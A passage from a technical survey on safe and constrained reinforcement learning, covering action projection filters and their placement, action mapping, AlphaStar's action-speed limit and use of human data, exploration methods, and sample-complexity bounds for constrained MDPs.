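Replacement was about as good as sampling on the drones but far behind on the other two tasks, so its win in the earlier study doesn't hold in general. The walking robot's unfiltered score is so low because exceeding the power limit ended the episode, and more than 92 per cent of possible actions exceed it. When PPO trained without the limit, it did slightly better than the best sampling method, but almost all its actions used too much power.

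The sampling methods also differ in training time. On the walking robot, shrinking the range made training 2.7 times slower than plain PPO. Cutting off the unsafe part of the policy's probability distribution, the most direct copy of a discrete mask, would have made it about 170 times slower, so there is no result for that version on this robot. All these methods need a convex safe set with a centre and edges that a program can compute. Projection can work directly from the safety conditions, which helps to explain why it remains popular despite its problems.

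### A filter in the environment or in the policy

A projection filter sits between the agent and the machine, and designers can treat it as part of either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) works out what difference this choice makes.

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm doesn't change. The agent proposes +1, the cart brakes at 0.94, and the agent records what happened after "+1". Its critic, a network that estimates action-values, learns how good each proposal is, including unsafe ones. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy network, the critic learns only about actions the cart performs, and the algorithm has to calculate how changing the proposal would change the filtered action.

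Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. They assume the safe action set is convex, so that every proposal has exactly one nearest safe action. The filter does not change safe proposals, so an agent in a filtered environment can copy any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions. Conversely, whatever the agent proposes, the filtered actions form a safe policy with the same return.

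For some algorithms, even the learning is identical. A2C, a policy gradient method, uses a randomised policy and learns the values of states, not of actions. It receives the same states and rewards, and adjusts the probabilities of the same proposed actions, wherever the filter is placed. If both versions start with the same parameters, they make the same updates throughout training.

The two designs differ when the policy is deterministic and improves by following the gradient of the critic's estimates, as in TD3, a widely used algorithm for robot control.

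### How projection loses gradient information

At 5 metres from the wall, the filter turns every proposal between −0.94 and +2 into −0.94. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing". Suppose the best action is −1.5 and the policy currently proposes +1. Slightly raising or lowering the proposal doesn't change how the cart moves, so the agent gets no indication that it should brake harder.

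With several controls, projection can remove only part of the gradient. Suppose an action has two components and the safe set is the square in which both lie between −1 and 1. The filter turns a proposal of (3, 0.5) into (1, 0.5). If the gradient of the return at that point is (−2, 1), the agent would gain by lowering the first component and raising the second. But a small change to the proposal's first component does not change the filtered action, so only (0, 1) reaches the policy. If the proposal is (3, 2), the filter moves it to the corner (1, 1), and the gradient that reaches the policy is zero.

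When the filter is part of the policy, the calculation itself causes this loss at every update with an unsafe proposal. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would cause the same loss, because it would assign equal value to all proposals that lead to the same action. But a real critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, so its estimates for those proposals are rarely exactly equal, and the remaining slope may point back towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to be more harmful when the filter is part of the policy, and their experiments with TD3 supported this.

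Aliasing can be fixed by making training depend on how far the filter moves each proposed action. If the filter is part of the environment, the usual fix is to subtract w times the square of that distance from the reward. When the filter changes a proposal of +1 to −0.94, the penalty is 1.94²w, or about 3.8w. For a proposal of 0, the penalty is only about 0.9w, so the agent again has a reason to move towards braking.

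If the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't help, because the filter would block the penalty's gradient too. The standard fix adds the squared distance directly to the policy network's loss. This term pulls unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe set and doesn't account for later steps. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic that learns the total future penalty of each proposal. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter. Because this critic accounts for future penalties, it can also steer the policy away from states where the filter would have to intervene again, and so into the interior of the safe set.

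### Four tasks and the effect of the repairs

Markgraf and colleagues tested these designs on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone in a vertical plane, steering around three obstacles to a goal, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They trained each version seven times and evaluated each run on ten seeds. The table gives average returns for TD3, which are all negative, so values closer to zero are better. For each repair, it shows the result with the best of four weights w between 0.1 and 2.

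| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the environment design was clearly better than the policy design on every task except the pendulum, and several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With repairs, at least one policy design matched or beat the penalised environment design in statistical tests on each task. However, the repaired versions used the best of four weights, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the repairs look somewhat better than they are because the unrepaired versions had no such choice.

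The penalty critic did best in tasks such as balancing, where good control keeps the machine well inside the safe set. In navigation, the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best action is usually at the edge of the set, so the distance loss was enough and learned more efficiently.

A reward penalty can also distort the task. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 meant that the filter never had to intervene, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building, weights of 1 and 2 also eliminated interventions and lowered the return. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved performance on both their tasks, but these results show that penalties need care. Because the filter already guarantees safety, reducing interventions is worthwhile only if it doesn't lower the return.

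With A2C, both designs had identical returns before any repairs, as the theory predicts. On the navigation task, every repair made A2C worse, and a reward penalty with a weight of 2 lowered its return from −19.5 to −56.1.

Putting the filter in the policy also slows training, because the algorithm must differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Training took 3.6 times as long on the navigation task and about 12 times as long for the drone and the building. The environment design is therefore a sensible first choice, and the repaired policy design is worth trying when better control justifies the extra computation.

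An earlier comparison of 13 algorithms, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* by Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), points the same way. They found that leaving the projection in the environment and adding a penalty was a strong, simple baseline. Putting the filter in the policy gave a higher return on HalfCheetah (7,306 against 6,787, both with penalties) but a lower one on Walker2d (3,292 against 3,767). These runs used unusually small batches because filtering in the policy was too slow at the normal size.

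Some earlier studies mixed the two designs, training the critic on filtered actions but updating the policy as if no filter existed. The critic is then never trained on unsafe proposals, so its slope there is arbitrary. Kasaura and colleagues also tested this mismatch on an arm-reaching task with a torque limit. The average return was −4.7, compared with 17.8 when the critic learned from the agent's own proposals.

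### Action mapping

Projection also works poorly when the safe set is in separate pieces. An aircraft heading for a tower can pass on the left or on the right. If the left is slightly nearer to the agent's proposed action, projection always sends the aircraft left, and the agent never learns from small changes to its proposal that the right might be better.

Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, divide the problem between two networks. The feasibility policy learns what is allowed. It takes the state and a code z, and turns each value of z into a feasible action. The objective policy then learns which z earns the most reward. For the cart at 5 metres, a perfect feasibility policy could be

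u = −1.47 + 0.53z, with z between −1 and 1,

which covers the safe accelerations from −2 to −0.94 and nothing else. The objective policy can choose any z it likes. As far as it is concerned the constraint has disappeared, and an ordinary algorithm can solve what remains. This requires the feasibility policy to produce every feasible action and no infeasible one. If it missed some feasible actions, the best one might be among them.

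The feasibility policy is a network trained before the main task begins. Its training requires a feasibility model, a program that checks whether an action is allowed and whether the agent can avoid violations afterwards. In each training round, the policy generates about a thousand actions for a given state, and the model checks slightly altered copies of them. Training then adjusts the policy so that its actions spread evenly over the feasible set. This process doesn't use the reward, so the agent can learn which actions are feasible without having to find ones that earn reward.

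Theile and colleagues first tested a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target position among up to 20 obstacles. The feasibility model was perfect, and staying still was always safe. Projection and action mapping both learned much faster than PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Action mapping reached a slightly higher final return than projection, with fewer violations but not zero. Adding replacement, so that the arm stayed still whenever the network produced an infeasible action, removed the violations and gave the best return. Replacement alone also prevented violations, but the arm learned almost nothing at first, presumably because the filter kept stopping it from moving.

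The other test used a simulated aircraft that had to collect up to ten targets among 30 obstacles. It could not stop or turn sharply, and each action was a curved path. The feasibility model was only approximate. It checked 64 points along each path for collisions and overly tight turns, and looked about two steps ahead.

SAC, a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions, nearly always ended its episodes in a violation. Its Lagrangian version violated the constraints slightly less often but earned very little return. Projection did much better because it pushed the aircraft around obstacles on the way to a target. Action mapping did better still. Its return rose early for the same reason, then jumped again between 5 and 10 million steps, when the objective policy had apparently learned to plan around obstacles itself. Each result comes from only three training runs.

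Projection is especially vulnerable to errors in an approximate model because it places actions exactly on the model's boundary between safe and unsafe. If that boundary is slightly wrong, those actions are the most likely to fail. Theile and colleagues had to give projection extra distance from obstacles and a tighter limit on turning. The feasibility policy tends to stay slightly inside the boundary because of how it learns from altered copies. This makes it more tolerant of errors but can exclude useful actions near the boundary.

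Action mapping's return also depended on the quality of the model. When the model checked only 4 points on each path, action mapping was barely better than plain SAC. Increasing the number of points to 32 raised the return considerably, but adding more made little difference. A moderately accurate model can thus be enough for good learning, though a path that clips an obstacle between two checked points still passes the test.

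Mapping was also faster than projection. The aircraft agent took 16.3 hours to train with mapping, including the time to train the feasibility policy, compared with 22.0 hours with projection and 13.0 with plain SAC. Choosing an action took 2.3 milliseconds with mapping, compared with 8.1 with projection.

Action mapping does not provide a hard guarantee, because it removes the constraint only if the map is ideal, and a neural network only approximates that map. Some error is unavoidable when the feasible set is in two pieces, as when an aircraft must turn left or right to avoid a tower. As z varies smoothly, the action moves smoothly from a left turn to a right turn, and for some values of z the aircraft flies straight at the tower. A machine that must never break the limit still needs a filter or a safe fallback after the network.

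Some limits must be met exactly. Power generation, for example, has to equal demand, so almost every action a network might output would break the limit. In *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), the network chooses only some components of the action. The method then solves equations for the rest and corrects the result to meet any remaining limits.

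### What the guarantee rests on

A filter's proof applies to the model, so the model has to cover everything the real machine might do. Suppose the model assumes that the cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but on a wet floor it brakes at only 1.6. If it starts braking 4 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, it hits the wall at 1.8 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that allows for the worst disturbance as well as typical behaviour. Engineers can compare the model with recordings of the real machine, but these may not include the worst conditions. If nobody can firmly bound the disturbances, the filter can guarantee safety only with some probability.

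The movements of other people and vehicles are harder to bound. Designers cannot guarantee that a cart will avoid someone who runs into it. They therefore often promise less, for example that the machine will not cause a collision, and exclude accidents it could not have prevented.

The filter also needs a measurement of the current state with a stated error bound. If the sensor reads 4 metres when the wall is 3.5 metres away, the cart brakes as the filter requires and still hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. Allowing for both weak brakes and a sensor error of half a metre would raise the required distance from 4 to 5.5 metres. If the measurement comes from a camera and a neural network, someone has to establish a bound on their error, which may be harder than verifying the filter.

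Each allowance shrinks the safe set, and the agent can only learn behaviour that stays inside it. If the filter were designed for braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the cart would need 16 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so it could never reach that speed in a 10-metre hall. A more exact safe set would allow more useful actions, but it takes longer to compute, and the filter has to finish before the next action is due.

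## StarCraft II: limited action speed and the search for strategies

Masks and filters determine which actions an agent may take, but the agent still has to find good ones. In 2019, this search was the hard part for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A layer of software between the agent and the game was enough to enforce a strict limit on how fast AlphaStar could act. Finding winning strategies took nearly a million recorded human games and 44 days of training.

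### A speed limit built into the interface

Earlier StarCraft programs could issue tens of thousands of actions per minute or view the whole map at once, which made comparisons with human players hard to interpret. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the limits they chose for AlphaStar with advice from professional players and the game's publisher. A software layer lets through at most 22 actions per 5-second window, not counting duplicates.

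This is a hard limit, a small budget that resets every few seconds. An agent that spends 20 actions in the first four seconds of a window has only 2 left for the last second. As with the van's fuel, the best action can depend on how much of the budget remains. AlphaStar's network receives its own past actions as input, so it has the information to work out how much is left. The limit holds from the first game, however badly the agent plays, and involves no cost signal or multiplier.

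In online matches as the Terran race, AlphaStar averaged 183 effective actions per minute and peaked at 571, while human players averaged 174 and peaked at 873. AlphaStar's figures come from the game's own counter, which evidently counts actions differently from the software layer, since the layer's limit of 22 actions every 5 seconds would allow only 264 per minute.

The interface also showed AlphaStar full details of enemy units only inside a movable camera view, and moving the camera was itself an action. In live matches, AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation, and it had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. The camera made the game harder. An agent trained only to imitate humans beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent in 87 per cent of games with the camera and 96 per cent without it.

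Vinyals and colleagues had tested an earlier version in December 2018 with a looser speed limit and no camera restriction. That version won all ten games against two professionals, but a prototype with the camera restriction later lost to one of them.

### Twenty correct choices

AlphaStar chose among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game took thousands of actions. The basic reward, given only at the end of the game, was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

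Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. If it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, it wins less often, so it learns to return to ground troops. Aircraft might be the better choice if used skilfully, but the agent would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps before gaining any benefit. Random variation almost never produces such a sequence.

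The delivery robot's 20 junctions show why on a much smaller scale. The agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two allowed actions, and gets a reward only if all 20 are correct. Random play succeeds with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

Even after a million tries, the chance of having seen a single reward is only about 61 per cent.

A mask of forbidden actions doesn't help here, because no action is forbidden. If each step also offered three forbidden actions, random play would succeed about once in 95 trillion tries without a mask and once in a million with one. Even with the mask, the problem would still be hard. In μRTS, by contrast, the mask was enough because harvesting was easy to find once the agent's orders were valid.

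To help further, the mask would have to block actions that are allowed but wrong. Each one it blocks doubles the chance of success, so blocking ten would raise that chance to 1 in 1,024. But the designer would need to know the right choice at ten of the steps, and a mask that made success certain would have to contain the whole solution.

A program can usually check at once whether an action is valid, meaning that the rules permit it, but whether the action is good depends on everything that happens afterwards. In StarCraft, the game can check whether a player has the resources and technology to build an aircraft, but it has no way to check whether building one is wise. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that the consequences of an early decision about which units to build may not appear until the armies meet much later.

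Other kinds of help make the 20-choice problem much easier without forbidding anything. The next table covers the case where a wrong choice ends the attempt and the agent always repeats a choice once it has earned a reward.

| Help | How it works | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent guesses every choice | About 1,050,000 |
| Imitation | Copying an expert makes each choice correct 90% of the time | About 8, to the first success |
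| Reward for progress | Every correct choice earns a reward | About 20 |
| Starting near the goal | The agent practises the last choice, then the last two, and so on | About 40 |

AlphaStar's training used imitation and rewards for progress.

### How human games guided AlphaStar

The network first learned to predict players' next actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and then trained further on 16,000 wins by stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

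Reinforcement learning then made the agent better at winning, while a penalty and a set of extra rewards kept it close to human play. The agent was penalised when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation agent. The extra rewards were for following a strategy taken from a human game, based on the order of the first 20 buildings and units and on which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Each extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the agent could still depart from the human plan.

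Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data mattered. Ratings here are on the Elo scale, where higher means stronger. A program that never acts is rated 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent 418 and its "elite" opponent 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
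| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the "very easy" opponent. The limit on speed can't explain this, because the best agent in the table played under the same limit. Starting from imitation wasn't enough either, since reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty. The penalty may have helped by keeping the agent from losing human strategies before it learned to use them well.

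These tests used one map, one pairing of races and at most 10 billion steps of training. At that scale, this algorithm needed human data, but another algorithm or longer training might not need it.

Strategies in StarCraft can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that plays only against its current self may go round the cycle without improving, so AlphaStar trained in a league. Its main agents played against themselves and saved copies of earlier players, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in either the main agents or the whole league. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

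The league still relied on human data, since it started only with agents trained by imitation, and some exploiters returned to that starting point during training (DeepMind, 2019). After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 saved players. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the game's highest tier, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

### When a limit helps or hinders the search

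The speed limit also affected what AlphaStar learned. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under tighter and looser limits, again in the simplified setting.

| Actions allowed, relative to AlphaStar's limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the allowance made almost no difference, but removing the limit lowered the rating by 148 points, about as much as removing the rewards for human strategies. A looser limit can't lower the best rating an agent could reach, because the agent can still act slowly, so the drop must come from learning. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents put more effort into perfecting the control of individual units and less into learning varied strategies.

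A further test by Vinyals and colleagues fits this explanation. The limit did not weaken the imitation agent, which had learned from humans and presumably acted at roughly human speed anyway. Extra speed harmed only the agents that went on to learn from rewards.

At 10 per cent of the allowance, or about two actions every 5 seconds, the rating fell by 395 points. Some of that fall must have come from battles that no player could fight well at that speed. The tight limit may also have made good strategies harder to discover, but the test can't separate the two effects.

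A limit can make the search harder even when it doesn't lower the best achievable return. Suppose the 20-choice problem has a shortcut through a forbidden room that reaches the same reward after only three correct choices. Without the limit, random play finds the reward about once in eight tries. A mask that closes the room leaves only the long route, which random play finds about once in a million tries. The best return is the same in both cases, and an agent that already knew the long route would still get it.

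### Strategy games without human data

Even in 2019, a system could learn a complex strategy game without using human games. OpenAI Five, which defeated a professional team at Dota 2, relied instead on hand-designed rewards for progress, and it played a version of the game with some rules simplified.

More recent agents need less help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's hidden base. The agent learned only from wins and losses against its current self, without human games, rewards for progress or a league.

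This did not work on the full game from the start, because the bases are at least 17 steps apart and a random player rarely captures one. Training began with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against a random opponent, the distance increased, until it reached the full range of 17 to 28 steps. This is the "starting near the goal" method from the table above. The rules and allowed moves stayed the same, but the agent now had wins to learn from in early games.

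After seven days on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test.

Straka and colleagues also found that rewarding progress made agents 150 Elo points stronger after 24 hours of training, but only 90 points stronger after 48 hours. These rewards therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, with at most 4,761 options per turn on its largest maps, so this success doesn't show that the same method would reach Grandmaster level in StarCraft.

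Similar methods have also worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars. Earlier projects had cost millions and fallen short of the best humans. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the system played 163 million games against itself and beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws.

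*Pluto*, a program available as a test version, plays full games of the older StarCraft: Brood War as any of the three races. It is a single network trained by self-play, with no scripted play.

### Searching when there is no opponent

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, and useful new strategies tend to stay within reach. Many problems lack this gradual progression, including single-player games with sparse rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player must cross several dangerous rooms in the right order and scores nothing for most of the way.

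Rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states is a common approach to exploration, but it often fails. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind score no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) separates the search from the learning. Its method runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy mostly repeats a randomly chosen action for a few steps. Any copy that dies restarts from the saved state of the surviving copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the least familiar state. If all the copies die, they restart from earlier saved states.

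The search produces a record of a successful game but no policy. A standard algorithm then learns a policy by practising from near the end of that record and gradually moving the starting point back. The table compares the final policies' average scores with results reported for earlier methods that also used no human games or game-specific knowledge. Go-Explore is an earlier method that returns to saved states.

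| Game | Mhammedi and Cohan | Go-Explore | Best method that rewards unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 196,312 | 43,791 | About 14,500 |
| Pitfall! | 101,972 | 6,945 | About 16,200 |
| Venture | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 |

Part of the lead over the last column comes from restoring saved states, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on a physical robot. Restoring states isn't enough on its own, though, because the search failed on Montezuma's Revenge when the method stopped favouring unfamiliar states.

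A strict limit helps this search because the method can abandon bad branches early. The games allow several lives, but Mhammedi and Cohan treat the loss of one life as failure, and in Pitfall! any loss of points as well. In the 20-choice problem, if every wrong choice killed the agent at once, it could save its state after each correct choice and finish in about 40 short attempts. If wrong choices led to more unfamiliar rooms instead, the search might have to cover a large share of the million possible routes.

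The same rule could keep the search from finding a solution that requires losing a life or giving up a few points for a larger gain later. Mhammedi and Cohan designed their method for problems where the agent can still make progress from any state in which failure is avoidable. They also drop the extra rules after the search and train the final policy on the game's original rewards, so it can learn to accept a small loss when that leads to a larger gain.

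## What a strict limit costs a learner that must explore

When a problem is small enough to list every state, theory can estimate how many episodes an agent needs, with and without a limit on cost. No theory could have predicted the 44 days AlphaStar took to find its strategies.

Suppose there are S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. Every step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed H. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start. It runs K episodes and then outputs a policy whose expected return should be within ε of the best feasible policy's. The sample complexity is the number of episodes needed to guarantee this with high probability.

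Without a limit, the sample complexity is about SAH³/ε². Like the other formulas in this section, this omits constants and logarithms, so it shows how the number of episodes grows, not the exact count. For 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, it gives 1.6 million episodes. Halving ε quadruples the number, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

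If the limit on expected cost is d, relaxed feasibility allows the returned policy an expected cost of up to d + ε, while strict feasibility allows no more than d. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows how many episodes are enough for each standard.

### Optimism about rewards and costs

An agent that explores at random may need very many episodes, as in the problem of 20 correct choices. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm is instead optimistic, adding a bonus to the reward of any action the agent has rarely tried. The agent therefore keeps returning to that action until it has enough data to tell whether the action is worthwhile. In the 20-choice problem, if a wrong choice ends the episode and the agent knows that outcomes never vary, an optimistic agent needs at most 21 episodes, because each failure rules out one wrong choice.

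The bonus is roughly √(V/N) + H/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and V is the variance of the estimated value of the next state. If V is 25 and H is 20, the bonus is 0.7 after 100 tries and about 0.05 after 10,000.

The algorithm subtracts a similar bonus from its cost estimates, so unfamiliar actions appear to have low costs. An agent that overestimated costs might reject the best feasible policy and never collect the data to correct its mistake. But with low estimates, some policies that look feasible will break the limit.

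The algorithm makes up for this by planning with a tighter limit, d − Δ for some small Δ, under strict feasibility. Under relaxed feasibility, it plans with a looser limit, d + ε/2, which uses half of the permitted violation.

### From an estimated model to a policy

Before each episode, the algorithm approximately solves a model made up of the estimated transition probabilities, the raised rewards, the lowered costs and the adjusted limit. It does this with T rounds of primal-dual updates, without running the agent, and rounds each new Lagrange multiplier to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The agent then runs one episode with an even mixture of the T resulting policies. After K episodes, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all the policies the agent has used.

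The algorithm updates its estimated probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, so a pair with 1,000 visits has caused only about ten updates. The rare updates and the rounding are there to make the proof possible. Errors in the model influence which policy the algorithm picks, which makes it hard to bound the model's error for that policy. With few updates and a finite list of multipliers, the proof can cover every case that might arise.

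Without a limit, the best behaviour from any step onwards depends only on later steps, so a proof can treat the steps one at a time. An expected-cost limit ties all the steps together, because a lower cost at one step allows a higher cost at another. Fixing the multiplier separates them again, which is why Liu, Li and Yang use a primal-dual method instead of solving the estimated problem directly.

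Sample complexity doesn't measure computation. Under relaxed feasibility, the number of planning rounds per episode, T, grows as H⁴/ε⁴, so the example above would need about 160,000 rounds per episode, ignoring constant factors.

### A hundred times as many episodes

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as with no limit at all. Under strict feasibility, it needs about

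SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The strict standard therefore multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)². With H = 20 and ζ = 2, that is 10² = 100. The table continues the example with 50 states, 4 actions and ε = 1.

| Standard | Slater constant ζ | (H/ζ)² | Episodes, before constants and logarithms |
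|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or relaxed feasibility | Any | – | 1.6 million |
| Strict feasibility | 10 | 4 | 6.4 million |
| Strict feasibility | 2 | 100 | 160 million |
| Strict feasibility | 0.2 | 10,000 | 16 billion |

The Slater constant depends on both the limit and the environment. If the safest policy has a cost of 1.8, a limit of 2 gives ζ = 0.2 and a limit of 3.8 gives ζ = 2. Raising the limit from 2 to 3.8 would therefore cut the number of episodes by a factor of 100.

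The factor (H/ζ)² comes from the return lost by tightening the limit. If the safest policy replaces the best feasible policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes, the expected cost is at most d − Δ and the return falls by at most HΔ/ζ. Liu, Li and Yang set Δ to ζε/(2H), which is 0.05 when ζ = 2. The safest policy is then used in only 2.5 per cent of episodes, and the return falls by at most 0.5, half the permitted error.

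But a margin of 0.05 protects the limit only if the cost estimates are accurate to about 0.05, while under relaxed feasibility an error of about 0.5 would be harmless. Making the estimates ten times as accurate takes about 100 times as many episodes. The relaxed result doesn't depend on ζ because loosening the limit creates room below it even when ζ is tiny.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

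Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that a strict limit makes learning harder for every algorithm. Their example, restated here with costs, is a choice between two actions. The first earns H and costs d + ζ, and the second earns nothing and costs d − ζ. The best policy within the limit d picks each action half the time. With H = 20 and ζ = 2, it earns 10.

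Suppose the agent overestimates the cost of the second action by 0.4. To meet the limit according to its own estimates, it must pick that action 56 per cent of the time, which lowers its return to 8.9. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 1, it could keep the even split, because the estimated cost would exceed the limit by only 0.2.

In general, an error of e in the estimate of this cost reduces the return by about He/(4ζ). To keep the loss below ε, the agent must estimate the cost to within a constant multiple of εζ/H. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this allowed error, which gives the factor (H/ζ)².

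The full proof uses a family of problems that each differ from a common base problem in the transition probability of just one state-action pair. An algorithm that works on all of them has to test every pair often enough to detect the difference, so the bound also includes the factor SA.

Vaswani and colleagues studied discounted problems that never end, in which the agent has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. They proved that strict feasibility in this setting requires at least about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples, and their algorithm needs only about that many. The algorithm takes ζ as an input, but the agent can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with relatively few extra samples.

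Liu, Li and Yang extend the bound to episodes by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H, without a separate proof for the episodic case. An episode provides H samples, but the transition probabilities can differ at every step, so there is also H times as much to learn. These two effects should cancel. They add that having to explore can't make the problem easier. A simulator can generate whole episodes, so an algorithm that beat the bound by running episodes would also beat it with a simulator.

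An agent with a generative model doesn't have to explore, since it can sample from any state directly. A strict limit still multiplies the number of samples it needs by the same kind of factor. The extra episodes are therefore needed to measure cost precisely, not because exploration is hard.

### The final policy and the policies used in training

Strict feasibility applies to the returned policy. That policy is an even mixture of the training policies, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. It can meet a limit of 4 even if early policies had an expected cost of 6, provided later ones were far enough below 4 to compensate.

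An agent with no prior knowledge can't avoid violating the limit while it learns. As *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out, the agent can't know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. It has tried nothing before the first episode, so any policy it chooses then might break the limit.

An algorithm can make violations rare. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* bounds the hard violation, which is the sum of the amounts by which each episode's policy exceeds the limit, with no offset from episodes that stay under it. If this sum is 1,000 over a million episodes, at most 10,000 of those episodes can have used a policy that exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. Under the paper's guarantee, the share of such episodes shrinks towards zero as training continues, but some violations remain.

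### Starting from a known safe policy

To respect the limit from the first episode, the agent needs some prior information, usually assumed to be a safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin m. This could be a cautious policy that engineers already use. The aim is to keep every training policy feasible while keeping regret low, where regret is the total return lost over K episodes compared with always using the best feasible policy.

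*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first algorithm that stays within the limit throughout learning and still achieves sublinear regret when the transition probabilities are unknown. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, adding a bonus to the cost of anything uncertain. Suppose the limit is 4 and the safe policy costs 3.5, so the margin m is 0.5. The agent repeats the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below 3.75. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it uses is feasible, and the regret grows as √K/m, where K is the number of episodes.

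The pessimism must cover errors in both the estimated transition probabilities and the estimated costs, but too much of it rules out good policies. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a smaller allowance that still covers these errors. Their regret bound grows as H²·⁵S√(AK)/m, compared with H³√(S³AK)/m for the 2021 algorithm. With 50 states (S) and 20 steps (H), the new bound is about 32 times lower.

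Another option is to try a policy before its safety is established, but only occasionally. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that makes a random choice before each episode. The agent runs the safe policy with probability

p = (w − d) / (w − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise, where w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost and c₀ is the cost of the safe policy. With d = 4 and w = 14, a safe policy that costs 3.5 lets the agent try the new one in 1 episode out of 21. A safe policy that costs 2 would allow 1 in 6.

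A larger margin therefore speeds up learning, so the algorithm first searches for a safer policy to use as its fallback. It stops searching when it finds one whose margin is at least half the largest possible margin, the Slater constant ζ. The regret grows as √K/ζ + 1/(mζ), where the second term comes from the search. In the example, m is 0.5 and ζ is 2, so the term that grows with K is a quarter of what it would be with the original safe policy.

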